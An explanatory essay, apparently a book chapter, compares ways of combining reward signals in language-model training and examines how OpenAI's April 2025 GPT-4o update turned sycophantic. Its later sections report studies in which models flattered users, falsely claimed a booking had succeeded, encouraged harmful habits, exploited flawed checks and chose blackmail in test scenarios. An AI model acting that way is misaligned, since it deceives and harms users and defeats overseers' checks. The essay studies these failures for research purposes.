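G3PO did better than every sum in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. These are the averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Rewards and rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% |
| Process reward model only | 36.4% |
| Sum, α = 0.2 | 36.0% |
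| Sum, α = 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Sum, α = 0.8 | 39.5% |
| Separate normalisation (GDPO) | 37.6% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

*G3PO* attributes the improvement to the strict priority of correctness. That priority can't explain the method's lead of 2.6 points over the sum with α = 0.8, which also puts every correct answer first. The lead may instead come from the wider gap between the advantages of correct answers. In the table of four answers, the two correct ones have advantages of 1.01 and 0.70 with the sum, but 2.00 and 0.67 with G3PO, so the policy learns much more from the difference between them. Chance may also have contributed, because the mathematics results come from a single run of each method.

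The second score isn't a human preference either, although *G3PO* describes process reward models as generally trained on human preference data. For the mathematics model, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had a language model continue each partial solution eight times. It labelled a step correct if any continuation reached the right answer, and kept only the solutions in which an AI judge located the errors in the same place. For the medical model, *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) had an AI judge label each step after reading the correct answer and relevant medical documents.

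Both models therefore estimate whether the reasoning is correct, which largely overlaps with what the check on the final answer measures. The experiments don't show how strict priority would work with a preference for something else, such as tact. Human labels were a realistic option for mathematics. In an earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained on human labels found faulty steps better than models trained on either kind of automatic label, with less than a third as much training data.

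Strict priority limited the damage when the policy learned to exploit the process reward model. After three times the usual amount of training, accuracy had fallen by 1.6 points with a plain sum but only 0.5 points with G3PO. The process reward model's average score for the reasoning still rose from 0.64 to 0.77, and the answers became almost twice as long. When every answer in a group is correct, G3PO ranks them by the process reward model's score alone, so the policy can still gain by exploiting that model.

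Here the designer decides which score takes priority, and no other score can overrule it. As with potential-based shaping, this protects the top reward even when it is wrong. If the check rejects a correct answer, that answer ranks below every answer the check accepted. A sum could rank it first, but only if α is below 0.5, and then a high score can also lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

Strict priority also works better when the first reward produces many ties, as a pass-or-fail check does, because the second reward only breaks ties. A reward model trained on human comparisons almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so if it came first, the second reward would hardly ever count. To put human judgement first, a designer would have to sort responses into a few broad classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable.

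### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Sometimes it is easier to say how much harm is tolerable than how many points of helpfulness it should cost. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses one model of human judgements for helpfulness, R, and another for harmfulness, C. Training maximises the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a limit d. To do this, it maximises

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of harm. Training adjusts the price as it goes, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

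Suppose a household robot can clean quickly, which earns 3 points from its owner and breaks 0.4 objects a week, or carefully, which earns 1 point and breaks 0.1. The limit is 0.2 broken objects a week, and each one subtracts a penalty of λ points. Quick cleaning scores higher when 3 − 0.4λ is above 1 − 0.1λ, which means λ is below about 6.7. Below that value, the robot always cleans quickly and breaks too much, so the penalty rises. Above it, the robot always cleans carefully, so the penalty falls. The best policy within the limit cleans quickly a third of the time, averaging 0.2 breakages and 1.67 points.

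At any moment in training, the combined signal is still a weighted sum. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, divides this signal by 1 + λ, so a λ of 6.7 gives weights of 0.13 on reward and 0.87 on cost. The designer sets the priority through the cost limit, and training finds the weight that meets it. In the robot example, λ could keep swinging around 6.7, and the robot would keep switching between routines. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) looks for ways to make such training settle on one policy, with minimum standards for several objectives at once.

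A limit also needs a meaningful zero point, which comparisons alone don't supply. According to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), the cost model therefore learns both from labels marking each response as safe or unsafe and from comparisons of which response is more harmful.

The limit applies to the average, so a policy can meet it with many harmless responses and a few very harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one later method requires the model to meet the limit with high probability, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its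 average.

In *BeaverTails* (2023), constrained training of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its responses' cost scores and raised their helpfulness scores. Both scores came from the reward and cost models, so they wouldn't reveal whether the policy had learned to exploit those models. Li and colleagues also tried Lagrange multipliers in their brevity test. The model solved 22.2% of problems, about as few as with a plain sum, so an adjustable weight does not necessarily prevent an easy reward from dominating training.

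Limits can also stop a policy from raising a score past the point where doing so is useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that finds the reward model score at which quality, as measured by a more trusted model, stops improving. It then trains the policy to aim for that score while staying as close as possible to the reference model. The multiplier on the score can become negative, in which case the policy learns to lower its score. Finding the right target requires a better measure of quality, which a designer with only one source of human feedback doesn't have.

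Errors in the cost model also change the weight that this rule gives to cost. If the model misses a certain kind of harm, the average cost looks low, the weight falls, and the policy is penalised less for the harms that the model does detect. If the model labels harmless responses as harmful and the policy can't meet the limit, the weight keeps rising until helpfulness has little effect on the update.

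### Using the lowest of several scores

Several scores may also be estimates of the same thing. A designer can train several reward models on the same human comparisons, from different random starting states, and use the lowest score as the policy's reward. The scores should be similar for familiar responses and differ more for unusual ones, where false high scores are more likely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several models partly because the other known remedies for overoptimization, larger reward models and more human data, are not always feasible.

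Suppose three reward models rate two responses.

| Response | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Unusual | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Averaging the scores ranks the unusual response higher, perhaps because one model scores it far too high. Using the lowest score ranks the familiar response higher, as does a milder rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the scores. The last two rules may also discourage a good response simply because it is new.

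Disagreement among these reward models is a sign of error because they all predict the same judgements, whereas each reward model in MaxMin-RLHF represents a different group of people. If the designer applies this rule to people with different values, it will treat a minority's strong objection or approval as uncertainty about what everyone wants.

The lowest-score rule needs no fixed priority among the models, because it uses whichever score is lowest in each case. One faulty model can therefore hold the policy back by underrating good responses, but it can't get a bad response approved on its own. The rule also fails when all the models share an error, as they would if they learned from the people who misjudged OpenAI's robot hand. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that combining reward models reduces the policy's exploitation of them but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share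 systematic errors.

### Averaging separately trained models

The last option is to combine whole networks. A developer can train one policy on each reward and then average their parameters:

θ = wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, and w is between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues list this as an existing way to combine rewards and trace it to 2023 work by Ramé and colleagues. Training doesn't require a combined score for each response. The developer can try several values of w afterwards without retraining the policies, whereas changing a weight in a summed score requires another training run.

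Averaging models' parameters doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters and outputs their product. It outputs 1 when both parameters are 1 and also when both are −1, but averaging those two versions sets both parameters to 0, so the output is 0. Developers therefore usually average models that started from the same parameters and have not moved far apart. They still have to test the result, because there is no formula for how much of each skill will survive.

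Developers can average reward models in the same way. The resulting network takes less compute to run than several separate ones, but developers can no longer see where the originals disagreed, so they can't penalise disagreement. According to Li and colleagues, averaged reward models also keep the errors that the originals shared.

Whoever picks w sets the priority and can do so after seeing how the candidates behave, which helps if the problem is visible in tests. But each policy trains on its own reward alone, so if a faulty check rewards negative answers, no other reward offsets the error in the policy trained on it. Averaging may then weaken the habit, but the developer can reduce it further only by giving up more of what that policy learned correctly.

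## When an added signal weakens another

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT days after releasing it because the new version had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI had added a reward signal to several existing ones, and it suspected that the new combination no longer limited sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

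OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company trains its models. After a model has learned to imitate good responses, OpenAI trains it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate the model's own responses. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Developers often test small changes to training separately and then combine them in one model.

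The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. When reward signals are added together, a new one can reduce the influence of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same.

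The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists user-reported examples, including one in which the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI's evaluations before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

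The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had also trained on. The expert testers' impressions were not part of the reward, so they were more likely to reveal the problem.

OpenAI's account, which the company calls an early assessment, does not establish how much the new signal contributed. OpenAI made several changes at once and published neither the signals' weights nor any training runs that left one change out. Its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account names more causes. Georgetown Law's brief says that OpenAI gave heavier weight to user satisfaction, but OpenAI said only that it had added a signal and that the primary one had lost influence. The brief also quotes an OpenAI model designer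 who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which could be a further cause.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training, but they can study training on user ratings in smaller models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's responses. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process.

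In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking, but the tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave worse ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users describe a harmful habit and give good ratings when the chatbot encourages it. The chatbot at first gave these users sensible advice, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the habit.

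Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in this second setting susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot also saw a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to give them this encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible, so it could evidently identify them from other cues.

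The way the method selects examples may help explain why so few users were enough. According to Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, it samples 160 conversations per round and trains on the 10 rated highest and the 10 rated lowest. With 2% of users susceptible, about three of the 160 conversations would involve a susceptible user. If those three got the highest ratings, they would make up 30% of the positive examples.

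Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add two existing sets of safety preference comparisons to the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the comparisons made up 75% of the data. The comparisons covered responses to other prompts, so they did not directly oppose the users' ratings of harmful encouragement.

In the second remedy, an AI judge checked the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped more than the first remedy, but no version of the judge was best in every setting. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. In other settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

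Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and none when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding the safety comparisons improved the test scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on these tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy worked.

Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of the settings with 11 chatbots of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained using GRPO. Half of the users were susceptible. When the chatbot acted as a therapist, larger models learned less harmful behaviour towards susceptible users, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. When it gave general advice, larger models learned more harmful behaviour, with a correlation of 0.81. Telling the general adviser that it was a therapist removed this positive correlation, perhaps because the role made larger models cautious.

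Safety training seems to explain the protection in the therapist setting, because two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots. Earlier training can therefore limit the effect of a reward that developers add later, but how much depends on the situation.

All of these users were simulated, and real people may rate differently. The experiments show that ratings can have this effect if a few users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how common such users are. They also used ratings as the main reward, whereas OpenAI added ratings to a larger mixture of reward signals.

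### When preference training increases sycophancy

Ordinary preference comparisons can favour agreement too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on them makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it with probability a. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy agrees with probability

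a m₁ / (a m₁ + (1 − a) m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

A reward model that scores correcting replies higher on average can still increase sycophancy. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while one in ten agreeing replies scores 5 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.5. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, training with a strong penalty of β = 5 lowers this to 19%. With β = 1, the few agreeing replies that score 5 count for much more, and agreement rises to 59%. A developer who tested only β = 5 would expect the same reward model to reduce sycophancy at β = 1.

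Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

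They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes a prompt rates the replies, because that person is more likely than a separate rater to share a misconception in the prompt. The conjecture would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up data, which comes from the people who wrote the prompts, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief in the prompt. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀. In the example with β = 1, it is about 1.76 points, which brings agreement back to 20%. Because this penalty only prevents an increase, it would not reduce any sycophancy already in the reference model. It also requires a detector of false agreement that stays accurate while the policy trains against it.

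The amount of sycophancy already in the reference model therefore matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses. The last stage for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used verifiable rewards.

| Test | Model | Before instruction training | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
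|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
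| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there once the models had learned to imitate example responses. The largest later increase came in the stage with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

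Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they count changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how far the user's claim shifts the model and how strongly the model favored its original answer. A claim that reduces the correct answer's lead by 2 points of log-odds overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Later training tends to make models favor their answers more strongly, so they may change fewer answers even if claims shift them just as much.

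Using this measure, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins in 13 versions of open models. Every model without instruction training already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. These models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, but all the versions with later training changed their answers more often.

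This second finding seems to contradict the first three rows of the table, where the models abandoned correct answers most often before instruction training, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues started with a simple objection and escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and an objection alone. A model could easily keep its correct answers in one test and abandon them in the other.

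Preference training is therefore only one of several causes of sycophancy, and sometimes a minor one. But earlier training doesn't explain the GPT-4o incident well, because the previous version was noticeably less sycophantic. Something in the update must have made the difference, and none of the open models was trained on a stream of ratings from its own users.

### Human preferences after flawed checks

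Human feedback can also be the signal that developers add later. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to exploit flawed automatic checks in the company's own training environments. According to a summary by Eshuijs and colleagues, this led the model to misbehave well beyond those environments, on safety tests and in realistic agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a job. Ordinary RLHF then improved the model's behaviour in chat, but problems persisted in agentic tasks.

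The checks had rewarded behaviour in tasks with tools, while people's preferences applied to conversations. A model can usually tell from the prompt which of the two it faces, so it can learn to behave well in conversation without changing what it does elsewhere. RLHF changes agentic behaviour only as far as what the model learns in chat generalises to agentic tasks. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments similarly treated susceptible users differently from everyone else.

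Anthropic found a related gap in its Claude 4 models, though with a different cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional agentic scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the training rewards had encouraged this, but concluded that the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools, had mostly failed to cover such situations. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to these conversations made the models improve faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests.

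Chat training can carry over better to agentic tasks, depending on what it teaches. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Although the model faced no dilemma and used no tools in these conversations, 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The effect of a signal therefore depends on the reasons given in the training examples as well as on where the signal applies.

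Another option is to apply the correction in the tasks where the problem arose. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model on agentic tasks in which breaking a stated rule could earn more reward than any permitted approach. Rule-breaking became very common even when only a quarter of the training tasks were of this kind. Penalizing violations in the same tasks then partly reversed the effect. An automatic check supplied the penalty, so the experiment does not show that human feedback on those tasks would work as well.

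### Finding the signal responsible

In each of these cases where a reward was at fault, one signal rewarded a behaviour that another signal either did not rate or did not penalise heavily enough. This differs from overoptimisation of a single reward model because each signal may be accurate enough for its original purpose. Developers can look for the problem by removing one signal at a time and by testing for qualities that no signal rewards.

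Removing signals can reveal problems that adding them one at a time would miss. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 2.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes to training reduces this lead by 1 point. With any one of the changes, the honest reply still leads by 1.5 points, so each change looks harmless. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.5 points. Removing any one of the three puts the honest reply ahead again, which would show that the combination was the problem.

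This may resemble what happened at OpenAI, which said that each change had looked beneficial individually. Because removing any of the three changes in the example fixes the problem, the test can't show which one contributed most. It also requires another training run for every signal. Kutasov and colleagues describe a less demanding routine at Anthropic, where researchers who suspect a particular training environment compare runs with and without it.

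A useful evaluation has to measure something the rewards do not, in situations where the harmful behaviour can occur. OpenAI's trial used real conversations, where the behaviour could occur, but relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the reward. The standard tests in Williams and colleagues' experiments did not depend on users' ratings, but they lacked the cues that set off the behaviour. For GPT-4o, a better test might have used conversations in which people describe false beliefs or risky plans, with someone other than the user judging the replies.

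Such a test loses much of its value once developers train on it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios similar to their blackmail test, the model did better on that test but not on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such scenarios.

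### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

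These measures mostly concern how OpenAI judges a finished model. The company did not say whether it would keep the thumbs-up signal or how it would weight it. By the end of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. According to a later Georgetown Law article (2025), OpenAI also promised to work with mental health professionals on defining, measuring and reducing harmful responses.

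OpenAI has since reported less sycophancy in its models. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article in the Hungarian technology publication PCWPlus, gives the company's figures for GPT-5. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The figures do not show whether OpenAI achieved this by changing the reward mixture.
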